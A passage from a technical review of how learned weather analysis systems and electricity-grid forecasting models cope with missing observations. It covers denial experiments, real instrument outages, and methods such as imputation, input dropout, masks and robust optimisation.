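where A is the variance of the analysis error and n is the number of working instruments. For a system without a background, the first term on the right disappears.

| Analysis | Error with background | Rise | Error without background | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.38 °C | | 0.71 °C | |
| First after the failure | 0.41 °C | 8% | 1.00 °C | 41% |
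| Fourth | 0.48 °C | 26% | 1.00 °C | 41% |
| Eighth | 0.53 °C | 37% | 1.00 °C | 41% |
| Long run | 0.54 °C | 41% | 1.00 °C | 41% |

Losing the instrument eventually raises the error by the same percentage in both systems. The full rise is immediate in the system without a background but builds up over several days in the system with one, so a short outage does much less harm to the latter. When the instrument returns, the system without a background recovers immediately, while the other takes days to lose the last of the extra error. Real systems have many more instruments that compensate for one another's loss, so their percentages are usually smaller.

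A system without a background can still use readings from before an outage if its observation window is longer than the outage. HealDA uses roughly the latest 24 hours of observations, so it still has older readings from the same instrument after a six-hour outage but none after a full day.

### FuXi Weather's two sets of runs

FuXi Weather is a learned system from Chinese research groups that makes an analysis every six hours and then a ten-day forecast. It takes in a background forecast and eight hours of satellite data, with a mask showing where data exist. The data come from five microwave instruments on three polar-orbiting satellites and from *radio occultation*, which infers temperature and humidity from how the atmosphere bends navigation-satellite signals. The system uses no data from weather stations or balloons.

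Sun and colleagues withheld one source at a time and did this in two ways. Both used a background, but from different places:

- In the first set of runs, the background always came from the control run, which had seen all the data. The system lost the instrument for one analysis, with an undamaged forecast to fall back on.
- In the second set, the background came from the system's own forecasts, which had also gone without the instrument. Each analysis passed its extra error on to the next.

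The first set therefore resembles the first analysis after a failure, and the second set resembles a loss that lasts for months. An outage of a day or two falls between them.

In the first set, each instrument mostly affected what it measures:

| Source withheld | Satellite | Main effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MWHS, humidity sounder | FengYun-3E | Among the largest losses for humidity and geopotential; also affected temperature and wind |
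| ATMS, temperature and humidity sounder | NOAA-20 | Similar, with the humidity loss mainly below about 10 km |
| MWTS, temperature sounder | FengYun-3E | Temperature, especially at high altitudes |
| AMSU-A, temperature sounder | Metop-C | Temperature |
| MHS, humidity sounder | Metop-C | Negligible |
| Radio occultation | Several | Geopotential, mainly at high altitudes |

Errors increased most for geopotential, rising by 20% at several altitudes. Geopotential describes how high a given air pressure lies, and its pattern shows the large-scale highs and lows. Losing a humidity sounder also made wind forecasts worse, even though none of these sources measures wind directly, because the system had learned to infer wind from the movement of moisture.

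In the second set of tests, withholding radio occultation made nearly every variable worse, whereas with an intact background it had mainly affected high-altitude geopotential. Sun and colleagues describe the error growth over the year as acceptable but don't define an acceptable limit. A vendor who reported only the tests with an intact background would overstate how well the system tolerates a long outage.

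They also trained a separate version with no background. With all the satellite data, its forecasts of geopotential at about 5.5 km were useful for 8.25 days, compared with 9.50 days for the normal version and 9.25 for ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The version without a background also had sharper peaks in error, particularly when real gaps occurred in the satellite data. This fits the example above, although the two versions differ in training as well as inputs.

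### Systems that start from observations alone

*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that systems that rely only on observations would be newly vulnerable to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades in the observing network. The available tests support part of that warning, but each withholds different observations.

Researchers at NVIDIA, NOAA and the MITRE Corporation built **HealDA** to produce an analysis from satellite, balloon, aircraft, buoy and other observations without a background forecast. Separate models then make the forecast. HealDA's 2022 test data had real gaps, both scattered ones and month-long outages in the microwave sounder data. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the long outages came from processing errors by the dataset's publisher, in which case the instruments were working.

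During these gaps, errors in most fields rose by about 5–10%. Geopotential errors varied more, and humidity errors at about 3 km had some sharp spikes that coincided with the sounder outages, for instance in May 2022. Gupta and colleagues consider this performance reasonably robust and attribute it to the way HealDA marks missing data.

The 5–10% figure comes from comparing different weeks of the year, because there was no second run with the missing readings restored, so some of the rise could be due to the weather. The test also left many other kinds of observation in place.

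Gupta and colleagues tried giving HealDA a background, but left it out because it improved the analysis by only about 10%, which they thought didn't justify the added complexity. That may be right for average accuracy, but they acknowledge that a background could make HealDA less sensitive to gaps. An operator who worries about outages might therefore find the added complexity worthwhile.

Microsoft's **OMG-HD** makes 12-hour forecasts for the contiguous United States from the past six hours of satellite, radar and surface-station readings. In *OMG-HD*, Zhao, Bian and colleagues (2024) withheld 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the input stations at random, without retraining the model, and accuracy declined only slightly. The model still beat HRRR, NOAA's physics-based short-range model, except for temperature and wind in the first two hours and the last four.

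Whether OMG-HD still beats HRRR is a weak measure of how much accuracy it loses when observations are withheld. With all its inputs, its average error was 13% lower than HRRR's for temperature and 48% lower for humidity. Its temperature error could therefore rise by 15%, and its humidity error by 92%, before HRRR matched it. The error curves are better evidence, and they show a small decline in accuracy.

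Random masking is also a mild test for a dense network like the one OMG-HD uses, which has more than 18,000 stations. With half of them missing at random, a given station and its four nearest neighbours would all be missing only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the model could use data from at least one of the five, and the radar and satellite data stayed complete. The AEMO incidents suggest a harsher test, such as removing every station in one state or all those that share a data link.

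**DAWP** predicts future satellite readings instead of ordinary weather variables. One network fills the gaps between satellite passes, and a second forecasts from the completed data. Gong, Fei and colleagues (2025) used four types of instrument (AMSU-A, ATMS, HIRS and MHS) and tested the system with one type withheld, then with three withheld.

Dropping any type of observation increased the errors. The system could still predict HIRS and MHS readings fairly well without their own past data, which suggests that the other instruments carried much of the same information. When only one type remained, ATMS was the most useful. It gave better predictions of the other three instruments' readings than those instruments' own data did.

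Drop-one and keep-one tests measure different things. If two instruments carry identical information, dropping either one doesn't affect the forecast, but dropping both may severely degrade it. Adding up low scores from a drop-one test therefore doesn't predict the effect of a larger failure. Keep-one tests are useful because they include the simultaneous losses that a drop-one test misses.

Dropping an instrument did relatively less damage to forecasts further ahead. Gong and colleagues took this as a sign that the system was not making full use of its observations at longer range. A simpler possibility is that later forecasts contain more error from other causes, which dilutes any difference at the start. For example, starting errors of 2 and 3 units have a ratio of 1.5. Combining each with an independent error of 4 units gives about 4.5 and 5, a ratio of about 1.1.

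Laloyaux and colleagues tested **GraphDOP**, ECMWF's observation-driven model, without withholding observations. They calculated how much the forecast error would change if each input reading changed slightly. Weather services have long used this method with physical models, and it takes less computing than a denial experiment because it estimates the contribution of every observation without a new run for each one. Because it measures the effect of small changes to a reading while all the others are present, it doesn't show how the model would respond if a whole instrument stopped. They suggest withdrawal tests but had not yet carried them out.

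The GraphDOP results do show where a gap in observations is likely to matter. In November 2022 the remains of Hurricane Martin were heading for Ireland. GraphDOP's 24-hour forecast of air pressure there depended most on satellite readings slightly to the west. The 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts depended most on readings further west. An operator planning two days ahead may therefore depend on instruments far outside its territory.

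Gupta and colleagues report that Aardvark Weather keeps only the most recent observation in each grid cell. They compared published accuracy scores and estimated from a graph that Aardvark's starting error for geopotential at 5.5 km was 62 m²/s², against about 47 for HealDA. Those scores come from normal operation, so they can't be used to rank the two systems during an outage.

### When a small loss is misleading

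A denial experiment can seem to rank instruments by importance, since an instrument may look dispensable if withholding its data barely changes the error. Sun and colleagues reasoned similarly about FuXi Weather, suggesting that leaving out less informative satellite data could reduce computation without reducing accuracy.

Later experiments with FuXiWeather2 cast doubt on such rankings. Its developers, several of whom had worked on FuXi Weather, kept the six-hourly cycle with a background but added more satellites, balloons, land stations and marine reports. They trained two versions of the part that produces the analysis.

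One version learned only from real satellite observations. Radio occultation data and readings from the two FengYun-3E sounders were missing for much of its training period. The training data began in 2018, but FengYun-3E did not launch until July 2021. For the other version, Xu and colleagues filled these gaps with simulated readings calculated from ERA5 with physical formulas.

Xu and colleagues then ran both versions with the same real observations, withholding one instrument at a time. In the version trained on real data, removing any of the three sources did much less damage than it had in FuXi Weather, and some errors fell. The same losses did far more harm in the version with simulated data. Withholding radio occultation increased the errors in almost every variable at almost every altitude.

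The instruments were identical in both tests, so the difference came from training. Xu and colleagues think the first version never learned to use sources that were rare in its training data. The second version was also more accurate overall when all the observations were present, which supports this explanation. A small loss of skill when observations are withheld may therefore mean that the model wasn't using a useful instrument.

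The second version does not give a reliable ranking either. Its simulated readings lacked the errors of real instruments, so it probably learned to rely too heavily on these three sources. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against judging the importance of observations from such experiments alone.

Their argument suggests another explanation for one FuXi Weather result. Withholding MHS had almost no effect, which Sun and colleagues attributed to its low resolution and few channels. But MHS is on Metop-C, the satellite with the most missing data during training, so the model may not have learned to use it. One result counts against this explanation: AMSU-A is on the same satellite, and withholding it did affect temperature.

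The result still helps someone choosing a forecast, because it shows how much a particular model depends on a particular source. Losing an instrument doesn't affect a model that ignores it, but that model may still be the worse choice. As with the degradation ratio, a model whose error rises by only a small percentage can still have a large error. Xu and colleagues compared each version with its own control run, so their percentages don't show which version was more accurate during the loss.

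The evidence is much weaker for deciding whether to fund an instrument. A fairer experiment would train one model with the instrument's observations and another without them, using enough real data for the first model to learn their value. Even then, the result would apply only to models of that design.

### From a worse analysis to a worse forecast

Lost observations affect the learned models now in operation at ECMWF and NOAA only through errors in the analysis. A test of FuXi Weather shows that a wrong reading can do more harm than a missing one. Sun and colleagues added 5 °C to a small patch of satellite readings near Typhoon Doksuri, and the system changed its humidity analysis around and downwind of that patch. The change was physically sensible if the difference in the readings was real. But FuXi Weather rejects only readings below 50 K or above 350 K, so it would also have accepted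 an instrument error of 5 °C. Deliberately falsified observations could mislead an analysis in the same way, and denial experiments do not test for them.

Once an error is in the analysis, the weather amplifies it. Gupta and colleagues write the growth as

error after time t ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

where λ is the atmosphere's own growth rate and δλ is the extra growth due to flaws in the forecasting model. If errors double in a day, a forecast that starts with twice the normal error is about one day behind. Smaller losses can be converted in the same way:

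lost lead time = doubling time × log₂(1 + rise in analysis error)

If forecast error doubles every day, a 5% rise in error is equivalent to losing about 1.7 hours of lead time, a 10% rise 3.3 hours and a 20% rise 6.3 hours. The doubling time depends on the variable and the lead time. In forecasts from HealDA's analysis, the error in geopotential at 5.5 km grew from about 67 to 326 m²/s² between the first and fifth days, doubling every 1.8 days. At that rate, a 10% rise would be equivalent to losing about 6 hours. These conversions are rough and don't apply once errors approach their upper limit.

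HealDA provides a direct test of what happens when a learned model starts from a poorer analysis. Gupta and colleagues took three existing models, FourCastNet3, Aurora and FengWu, and started each from ERA5 and then from HealDA. They did not retrain any of them. By their estimate, the error in learned analyses such as HealDA's is about twice that of ERA5. The forecasts lost the following amounts of useful lead time:

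| Forecasting model | Lead time lost |
|---|---|
| FourCastNet3 | Up to 12–18 hours |
| Aurora | About 12 hours |
| FengWu | About 18–24 hours |

The error curves from the two starting points were almost parallel. In FourCastNet3, the model examined most closely, errors grew no faster from HealDA's analysis than from ERA5, even though the model had not been trained on HealDA's analysis. The forecasts from HealDA were less accurate because they started with a larger error.

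An earlier FuXi model handled such a change less well. Sun and colleagues found that its forecasts became markedly less accurate when it started from FuXi Weather's analysis. A four-day forecast from that analysis was about as accurate as a five-day forecast from ERA5. The researchers retrained part of the model to reduce the problem. FuXi Weather's analysis had larger errors than HealDA's, which may explain some of the difference. A service that plans to switch to another centre's analysis during an outage should therefore test its model with that analysis first.

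Two analyses with the same RMSE can produce forecasts of different quality, because errors grow faster at some spatial scales than at others. HealDA's overall errors for temperature at about 1.5 km altitude and humidity at about 3 km were similar to those of ECMWF's operational analysis, but more of HealDA's error was in patterns around 1,000 km across, where forecast errors grow fastest. Its error was lower at the smallest scales because it had smoothed out the detail.

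None of the HealDA experiments included a physical model, so they can't show whether learned models are more or less sensitive to a degraded analysis than physical ones. In a related study in 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig compared a physical model with the learned model Pangu-Weather. When the starting errors were as large as those in current analyses, errors grew in fairly similar ways in both models. When the starting errors were tiny, the learned model failed to reproduce the fast early growth seen in the physical model. Lost observations make the starting error larger, so the first result is more relevant here. That result is reassuring, but Selz and Craig perturbed a complete analysis and did not remove instruments.

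Smoothing can also make a learned forecast look less sensitive to missing observations than it is. Gupta and colleagues note that models trained to minimise error many days ahead tend to behave like an average of many possible forecasts. Such a forecast has a low RMSE partly because it leaves out sharp features. Withholding an observation that would have helped to place a sharp cool change may barely affect the RMSE, because the model would have blurred the change anyway. For electricity demand, the timing of that change may matter most.

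### Aircraft, balloons and satellites

Weather services use temperature and wind measurements from airliners. In spring 2020 the pandemic grounded most flights, and the World Meteorological Organization reported that aircraft measurements fell by an average of 75–80%. ECMWF had already run a denial experiment that left out all aircraft reports. Without them, errors in its short-range forecasts rose by up to 15% for wind and temperature at cruising height and by up to 3% for surface pressure.

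The effect of the real loss was harder to establish. Ying Chen of Lancaster University compared forecasts from that spring with those from earlier years and reported that accuracy had fallen. Bruce Ingleby and colleagues at ECMWF objected that forecast skill varies too much with the weather for such a comparison to isolate the effect of the missing aircraft observations. They found it difficult to see any significant drop in global forecast skill.

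A denial experiment generally can't measure the effect of a real loss of observations, because it needs a control run that includes the missing data. The aircraft grounded in 2020, for example, never took the observations that a control run would need. The best substitute is to withhold similar observations from a period when they did arrive. All the evidence from 2020 concerns physical models, since learned global models that could compete with them did not appear until 2022.

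In early 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff, suspended balloon launches at several sites, including Kotzebue in Alaska, Omaha in Nebraska and Rapid City in South Dakota. It cut several other sites from two launches a day to one. Balloons measure temperature, humidity and wind from the ground up through the atmosphere, which few other instruments do. The GraphDOP results suggest that gaps in observations over the Great Plains could affect forecasts further east a day or more later.

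The denial tests of learned systems described above provide almost no evidence about the effect of losing balloon data. HealDA and FuXiWeather2 use balloon data, but the missing data in the HealDA test came from microwave sounders, and Xu and colleagues withheld only data from satellite instruments. FuXi Weather, OMG-HD and DAWP use no balloon data, so the cuts would not affect their inputs. The cuts could still affect a learned model that starts from a conventional analysis.

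Satellite losses are easier to relate to the tests. NOAA retired three old polar-orbiting satellites in 2025, NOAA-18 in June and NOAA-15 and NOAA-19 in August. The effect on the two systems that used them in research would be large:

- DAWP took its AMSU-A, HIRS and MHS data only from NOAA-18 and NOAA-19. With the same sources, only ATMS would now remain. This matches one of the keep-one tests, and happens to be the most favourable of the four, though still worse than having all the instruments.
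- FuXiWeather2 used AMSU-A from five satellites, of which three have gone. It has also lost one of three sources of MHS data and its only source of HIRS data. Xu and colleagues withheld one type of instrument at a time, so they did not test this combination.

FuXiWeather2 also uses data from a microwave instrument on US military weather satellites. In 2025 the US government announced that it would stop distributing those data at the end of June. It later said it would continue until the instruments failed or the programme ended in September 2026.

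The planned retirement of an instrument gives developers time to retrain the model, unlike a sudden outage. Every month, Sun and colleagues retrained the part of FuXi Weather that makes the analysis, using the most recent year of data. Its accuracy improved substantially over the test year compared with a version they left unchanged. But a year-long training window still includes data from a retired instrument for up to a year after its last reading, so the model would need separate testing without that instrument from the day of its retirement.

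## Building models that tolerate missing inputs

A model with only two sensors shows how much depends on what replaces a missing reading. The target is

y = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

Both inputs are *standardised*, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. They might be temperatures at two stations in one region. With both readings the model makes no error. Then x₂ drops out:

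- If software fills the gap with the channel's average, 0, the forecast misses by 0.5·x₂. The mean squared error is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25.
- If it estimates x₂ as 0.8·x₁, the estimate has an error variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The forecast's squared error falls to 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09.
- If it writes a zero in the original units, and that zero lies four standard deviations below the average, the forecast misses by 0.5·(x₂ + 4). The squared error is 0.25 × (1 + 16) = 4.25.

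A forecast that ignored both sensors and always predicted the average would have a squared error of 0.9, so the false zero is far worse than having no sensors. If the two inputs have a simple linear relation, no method can get the error below 0.09, because x₁ holds no further information about x₂. It is difficult to get close to that limit with dozens of channels without losing accuracy when every sensor works.

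### Filling the gap

*Imputation* means filling a missing input with an estimate before the model runs. It takes the least effort because the forecasting model stays the same. For that reason, accuracy with complete data doesn't change either.

Suppose both stations average 18 °C with a standard deviation of 6 °C, and the working one reads 30 °C. The estimate for the other is 18 + 0.8 × 12 = 27.6 °C, whereas filling with the average gives 18 °C. With more channels, the same calculation becomes

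estimate of missing channels = C_mw × C_ww⁻¹ × working channels

where every channel is standardised, C_ww holds the correlations among the working channels, and C_mw holds those between the missing and working ones. An operator needs a stretch of past data in which all the channels worked, but no record of past outages. The software picks out the relevant correlations for whichever channels are missing, and for a few dozen channels the calculation takes a negligible amount of time.

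*Legendre Memory Unit with A Multi-Slice Compensation Model* (2026) compares two ways of filling short gaps in wind speed data at one wind farm. Over a gap of five readings, using data from neighbouring farms gave an average percentage error 60% lower than using the farm's own record. The error within the gap was still about 7.5 times as large as with the real readings. The test covered only a few gaps at one site, so the finding that neighbouring farms' data works better is more trustworthy than the size of the improvement.

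*Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024) describes two more elaborate ways to fill a gap. One copies values from a similar case in the training data, and the other trains a second network to reconstruct the missing sensor's data. Both add a component that can itself fail or go out of date.

Replacing a missing input with a good estimate can still bias a forecast when the model is not linear. Below a turbine's maximum output, the power available in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the missing speed is equally likely to be 6 or 10 m/s, the best estimate is 8 m/s, whose cube is 512. But the average of the two cubes is 608, so the forecast is about 16% too low. A model trained without that wind channel would learn the average output directly.

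### A separate model for each pattern

The obvious way to avoid the bias is to train another model on the remaining channels. In the two-sensor example, the new model is y = 0.9·x₁, which reaches the minimum error of 0.09. The main model stays in use when all the sensors work, so accuracy on clean data is unchanged.

Training a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs requires too many models. Each channel is either present or missing, so n channels have 2ⁿ patterns. Three channels have 8, and 24 have 16,777,216. At one second of training per model, 24 channels would take 194 days, and many systems need a separate set of models for each forecast horizon. Training a model only after a failure avoids this, but may take longer than a five-minute dispatch cycle allows.

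An operator can greatly reduce the number of missing-data patterns to cover by preparing only for likely failures. If at most two of the 24 channels are missing, there are 301 patterns. If all the channels arrive over four data links and each link fails as a whole, there are only 16. AEMO's incidents, in which data from whole companies or regions often disappeared at once, suggest that grouping channels by link is reasonable. Someone still has to test and update every model, and decide what happens when an unplanned pattern occurs.

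Switching between models can also make a forecast jump, much as the calculated demand for Victoria did in April 2023 when a data link kept dropping out. A forecasting system should therefore wait for several good readings before it switches back.

A dedicated model can't replace information that no other input contains. *Multi-site Learning for Forecasting Day-Ahead Wind-Power Production for Onshore Wind Farms* (2026) retrained a network for British wind farms without wind speeds and gusts, and the mean absolute error rose from 5.53 to 8.12 MW, or 47%. The remaining inputs weren't good enough substitutes, and a cleverer way of handling the gap would probably not have helped much.

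### Masks and input dropout

A single model can learn to handle many patterns of missing inputs if its training examples include them. *Input dropout* hides some inputs at random during training, usually by setting them to zero, while the target stays the same. A *mask* is an extra set of inputs that marks which values are real. Without a mask, a zero could be either a missing reading or an average one, because standardisation sets the average to zero.

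The two-sensor example shows what each part contributes. Here training hides only x₂, and the model is otherwise free to choose the best weights:

| Training | Error with both sensors | Error without x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No input dropout | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₂ hidden 20% of the time, no mask | 0.010 | 0.146 |
| x₂ hidden 50% of the time, no mask | 0.031 | 0.101 |
| Input dropout with a mask | 0 | 0.09 |

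Without a mask, the model has to use the same weights whether or not x₂ is missing. When x₂ is missing half the time in training, the best weights are about 0.79 for x₁ and 0.26 for x₂, a compromise that makes forecasts less accurate even when both inputs are present. With a mask, the model can use 0.5 and 0.5 normally and 0.9 for x₁ when x₂ is missing. The mask must be able to change the weight on x₁, as it can in a neural network, because only adding a constant to the forecast wouldn't help.

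This ideal result assumes a model flexible enough to learn every case and enough data to learn it from. Real models often fall short. Mena and colleagues hid whole sensors at random during training, and their models lost less accuracy when sensors were missing but were less accurate when every sensor worked. The worst case was a model of fine-particle pollution in five Chinese cities. With every sensor present, the share of variation it explained fell from 0.917 to 0.525, so its squared error was almost six times as large. The drops on the other two datasets were much smaller, from 0.714 to 0.655 for vegetation moisture and from 0.648 to 0.598 on a crop identification score.

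They suspect that the training data included too few complete examples. The pollution data came from three groups of sensors, and the best setting hid each group with a probability of 45%. If the choices were independent, all three were present in only about 17% of training batches. The method as they describe it also has no mask, so it involves the same compromise as in the table. Complete examples become rarer as channels are added. Hiding each of ten channels 20% of the time leaves all ten present in 11% of examples. A developer can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of the training data for complete inputs.

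Mena and colleagues took their idea partly from earlier work that hid random dates in series of satellite images. Windmann and colleagues cite Chauhan, Raghuveer and colleagues for *variable subset forecasting*, in which some of the variables used in training are unavailable when the model runs.

*Exogenous Dropout* (2026) applies input dropout to a forecast's supporting channels, such as weather, but not to the history of the quantity being forecast. At each training step it hides each channel with probability p, and multiplies those that remain by 1/(1 − p):

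new value = m × old value / (1 − p)

where m is 0 for a hidden channel and 1 for the others. With p = 0.2, the remaining values grow by a quarter, which keeps the average input the same as without dropout. A channel disappears over its whole length, including any future values such as a temperature forecast. This matters for load forecasting, because losing a weather provider usually removes the forecast as well as recent readings. The rule adds one line to the training code and nothing to the running cost. It doesn't include a mask, although a developer could add one.

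Input dropout works best when it hides together the channels that tend to fail together. *RESCAST-100K* (2026), a dataset for forecasting household electricity use and indoor temperature, provides a masking routine that hides groups of related inputs, such as all the weather channels or all the heating and cooling settings. The routine does not hide past values of the target, and it lets the model distinguish a missing input from a real zero. A grid operator could group its own inputs by the data link or supplier they share.

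Some load models apply the idea further inside the network. *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2026) uses *embedding dropout*, which hides the network's internal representation of one part of the input. The paper tests the model on demand data from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. It also uses the technique to hide all but one part of the input, which shows what that part contributes to the forecast.

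*Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting* (2026) trained three versions of a solar power model in different ways, then removed some or all of the weather forecast at 139 solar sites that the models hadn't seen. Errors rose in all three. The version trained both to forecast and to fill in randomly hidden variables was only slightly affected when part of the weather forecast was missing. Another version, trained only to reconstruct hidden data, had the smallest relative rise in error but was less accurate with the full weather forecast.

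Masks have also helped in weather forecasting, where HealDA's developers credited its tolerance of satellite gaps to how it marks missing data. In all these cases, the mask must be accurate. If a frozen sensor's readings are still tagged as good, the model treats the stale value as real, and training with input dropout does little to prepare it for that.

### Channels that report at different intervals

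Many models are designed for data in which every channel has a reading at every time step, but real channels often don't. *Towards Robust Real-World Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset in which wind output arrives every five minutes and solar output every 20, so a day contains 288 wind readings and 72 solar readings. Making them match would require discarding three-quarters of the wind data or inventing three-quarters of the solar data.

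Their model, ChannelTokenFormer, accepts channels of different lengths. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts each channel into patches of consecutive readings. The patch length depends on the strongest repeating cycle in that channel.
2. It turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that summarises it. If every reading in a patch is missing, it leaves the token out, so no invented value enters the calculation.
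3. It gives each channel one or more summary tokens, which collect information from that channel's patches and from other channels.
4. It makes the forecast from the summary tokens alone, so the number of surviving patches can vary.

For example, a day of wind data split into hour-long patches would have 24 patches, and an outage covering three whole patches would leave 21. If a gap covered only part of a patch, the patch would stay and the software would still have to fill in the missing readings. Patches are also hidden at random during training, which is a form of input dropout.

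This takes more work than adding a mask because it requires replacing the forecasting model. The computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of their number, so doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples it. Jang and colleagues found the resulting delay acceptable for realistic numbers of channels.

The paper tests the model on four public benchmarks, adapted to have unequal reporting intervals, and on air-quality data and records from a ship carrying liquefied natural gas. It reports better accuracy and robustness than other methods. None of the six datasets covers regional demand, though the wind and solar data are relevant to grid forecasting.

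They assume long gaps are easy to detect because most channels rarely show long runs of zeros unless a device has failed. On a power grid, however, solar farms report zeros every night, so the system needs a reliable mask from another source to mark which values are missing.

### Repairing the network's internal representation

Some forecasting networks combine all their channels into a shared summary and use it in forecasting each channel. When a sensor fails and software substitutes an average, that false value enters the summary and can worsen forecasts for sensors that still work.

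Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, use a network that summarizes each channel's history as an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers, before combining the channels. If a sensor is missing, an added part of the network predicts its embedding, rather than its readings, from the embeddings of the working sensors. During training, they hide each channel with a probability of 30%, and the network learns to predict the hidden embedding. They also train it on complete data at every step to protect its accuracy when no sensor is missing.

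The main tests used three networks of road-traffic detectors in California. Half the detectors in each network went dark, and Shabanpour and colleagues measured errors only for the half that still worked. They report accuracy relative to PatchTST, which here forecasts each sensor from its own history and is unaffected when others fail. Their figures imply these degradation ratios:

| Network | Detectors | Gap filled with the average | Gap filled by latent completion |
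|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 1.88 | 1.02 |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 1.17 | 0.85 |

On PEMS03, the ordinary network was 43% more accurate than PatchTST with all detectors working, but less accurate once half had failed. The repaired network lost almost no accuracy when half failed, and with all detectors working it was about as accurate as the ordinary network. The ratio of 0.85 on PEMS08 is odd because it means the forecasts improved when half the inputs were missing. This is hard to interpret with only two training runs per setting.

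Filling in the average is easy to beat, so estimates from the working detectors are a fairer baseline. Shabanpour and colleagues made these estimates with *ridge regression*, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. Compared with filling in the average, it reduced the error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04. Latent completion cut the remaining error by 13.9% and 28.6%, respectively. On PEMS03, the simple linear estimate alone therefore provided most of the benefit.

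They argue that an embedding is easier to predict than the readings behind it because it is smaller. But in these tests each detector's history had only 96 readings, while the embedding had 512 numbers. The advantage may come instead from training the repair together with the forecaster. Hiding channels in training was not enough by itself. The same trained network's errors were 31–38% higher when it received average values instead of completed embeddings.

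The results for electricity are much less encouraging. On hourly consumption data for 321 customers, combining the channels improved accuracy by only 4.4%. After half of the channels failed, the repaired network kept an advantage of 4.3%, but the repair itself made no measurable difference. Each customer's own history evidently provided most of the useful information. Wind farms that share the same weather might benefit more, but nobody tested that here. An operator can first compare a model that combines channels with one that treats them separately. If the two are equally accurate, the separate model is preferable because it is simpler and a failure in one channel doesn't affect its forecasts for the others.

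The method also helps less in short outages, because it discards the readings from before the failure. Compared with repeating the last reading, it cut the error by 47% when a detector was out for the whole eight-hour history, but by only 9.4% when the detector was out for a quarter of it.

The repair adds 1.2–1.3 million parameters to a network of 3.75 million and roughly doubles the training work. Forecasts took 9–69% longer than with ridge regression, but still only a few milliseconds. The bigger limitation for a grid operator is that the tests scored forecasts only for working sensors. An operator forecasting a region's total wind output also needs forecasts for the farms that have stopped reporting.

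### Training for the worst missing inputs

Input dropout prepares a model for random patterns of missing inputs. *Robust optimisation* prepares it for the most damaging ones. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, developed a version for wind power. They write the problem as

min over θ of ( max over α in U of L(y, f(x(α); θ)) )

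Here θ is the model's weights, L is its average error, and f is its forecast. The list α contains a 1 for each missing input and a 0 for each available one, and x(α) is the input with zeros in place of the missing values. U, the *uncertainty set*, contains every α with up to a chosen number of missing inputs. The inner maximum is the largest error that any α in U can cause, and the outer minimum is the smallest this error can be over all choices of weights.

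In the two-sensor example, where only x₂ is at risk, the solution with the lowest clean error has weights of 0.9 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂. Its error without x₂ is 0.09, the best possible, but its error with both sensors rises from 0 to 0.058. Training for the possible loss of x₂ gives it too little weight when both sensors work.

An adaptive rule avoids much of this cost by letting the weights depend on what is missing:

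forecast = (w + Dα)ᵀ x(α)

The list w contains the normal weights, and D is a table of corrections. In the example, the weight on x₁ is 0.5 + 0.4·α₂, which equals 0.5 when x₂ is available and 0.9 when it is missing. A model with 24 inputs that can fail needs only about 600 corrections, compared with 16.8 million separate models. When two inputs are missing, however, the rule adds their corrections together, even if a different adjustment would be right. Stratigakos and Andrianesis apply the same kind of correction in every layer of a neural network.

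They then divide U into groups of patterns and train separate weights for each group. Earlier methods grouped patterns by the number of missing inputs, so losing the most important reading counted the same as losing the least important one. The new method learns the groups from data:

1. Start with all the patterns in one group. Train one set of weights for its best case, with every input available, and another for its worst case.
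2. Find the group with the largest gap between its best and worst cases.
3. Find the input whose loss does the most damage in that group. Split the group into patterns that include this input and patterns that lack it.
4. Train new weights and repeat until there are enough groups or the gaps are small.

The software searches greedily for the most damaging pattern of missing inputs, because trying every pattern would take too long. It tests the removal of each input, keeps the most damaging removal, and then does the same with the inputs that are left. With 24 inputs, this takes at most 300 trials. The search may miss the true worst case, because two losses that are harmless separately can be damaging together, but it is fast enough to repeat throughout training.

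When the forecast runs, the software looks up the group that matches the missing inputs and uses its weights. With ten groups, there are 20 sets of weights to store. When all inputs are available, the forecast uses the ordinary model's weights, so this design doesn't reduce accuracy in that case. It also needs no record of past outages.

The test used 2018 data from eight neighbouring wind farms in northern New York, with a total capacity of about 1,127 MW. The model received the last three 15-minute readings from each farm, 24 inputs in all, and a weather-based forecast that was always available. It was trained on half the year's data and tested on the other half. The published results cover one 100 MW farm.

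Stratigakos and Andrianesis simulated random outages of different frequencies and lengths. In the hardest test, a working farm had a 20% chance of dropping out at each step and a missing one had a 90% chance of staying out. The average outage therefore lasted two and a half hours, and each farm was missing two-thirds of the time. The adaptive linear model with ten learned groups had these errors (RMSE):

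| Forecast horizon | All readings available | Hardest outage test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.58% | 8.1% |
| 1 hour | 7.97% | 11.3% |
| 2 hours | 12.12% | 14.5% |
| 4 hours | 16.73% | 18.4% |

The MSE degradation ratio is about 10 for forecasts 15 minutes ahead but only 1.2 at four hours, where the weather forecast matters more than the latest readings. Much of the error at short horizons is unavoidable with so much data missing.

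At 15 minutes ahead, increasing the number of learned groups from one to 20 cut the model's RMSE from 16.06% to 7.51%, but going from 20 to 100 cut it by only another 0.08 points. The first split was on the farm's own latest reading and the second on the latest reading from a neighbouring farm, so losing a few inputs caused most of the added error. Across all the outage tests, errors at 15 minutes ahead were 39% lower with ten learned groups than with grouping by the number of missing inputs, but at four hours they were only 7% lower.

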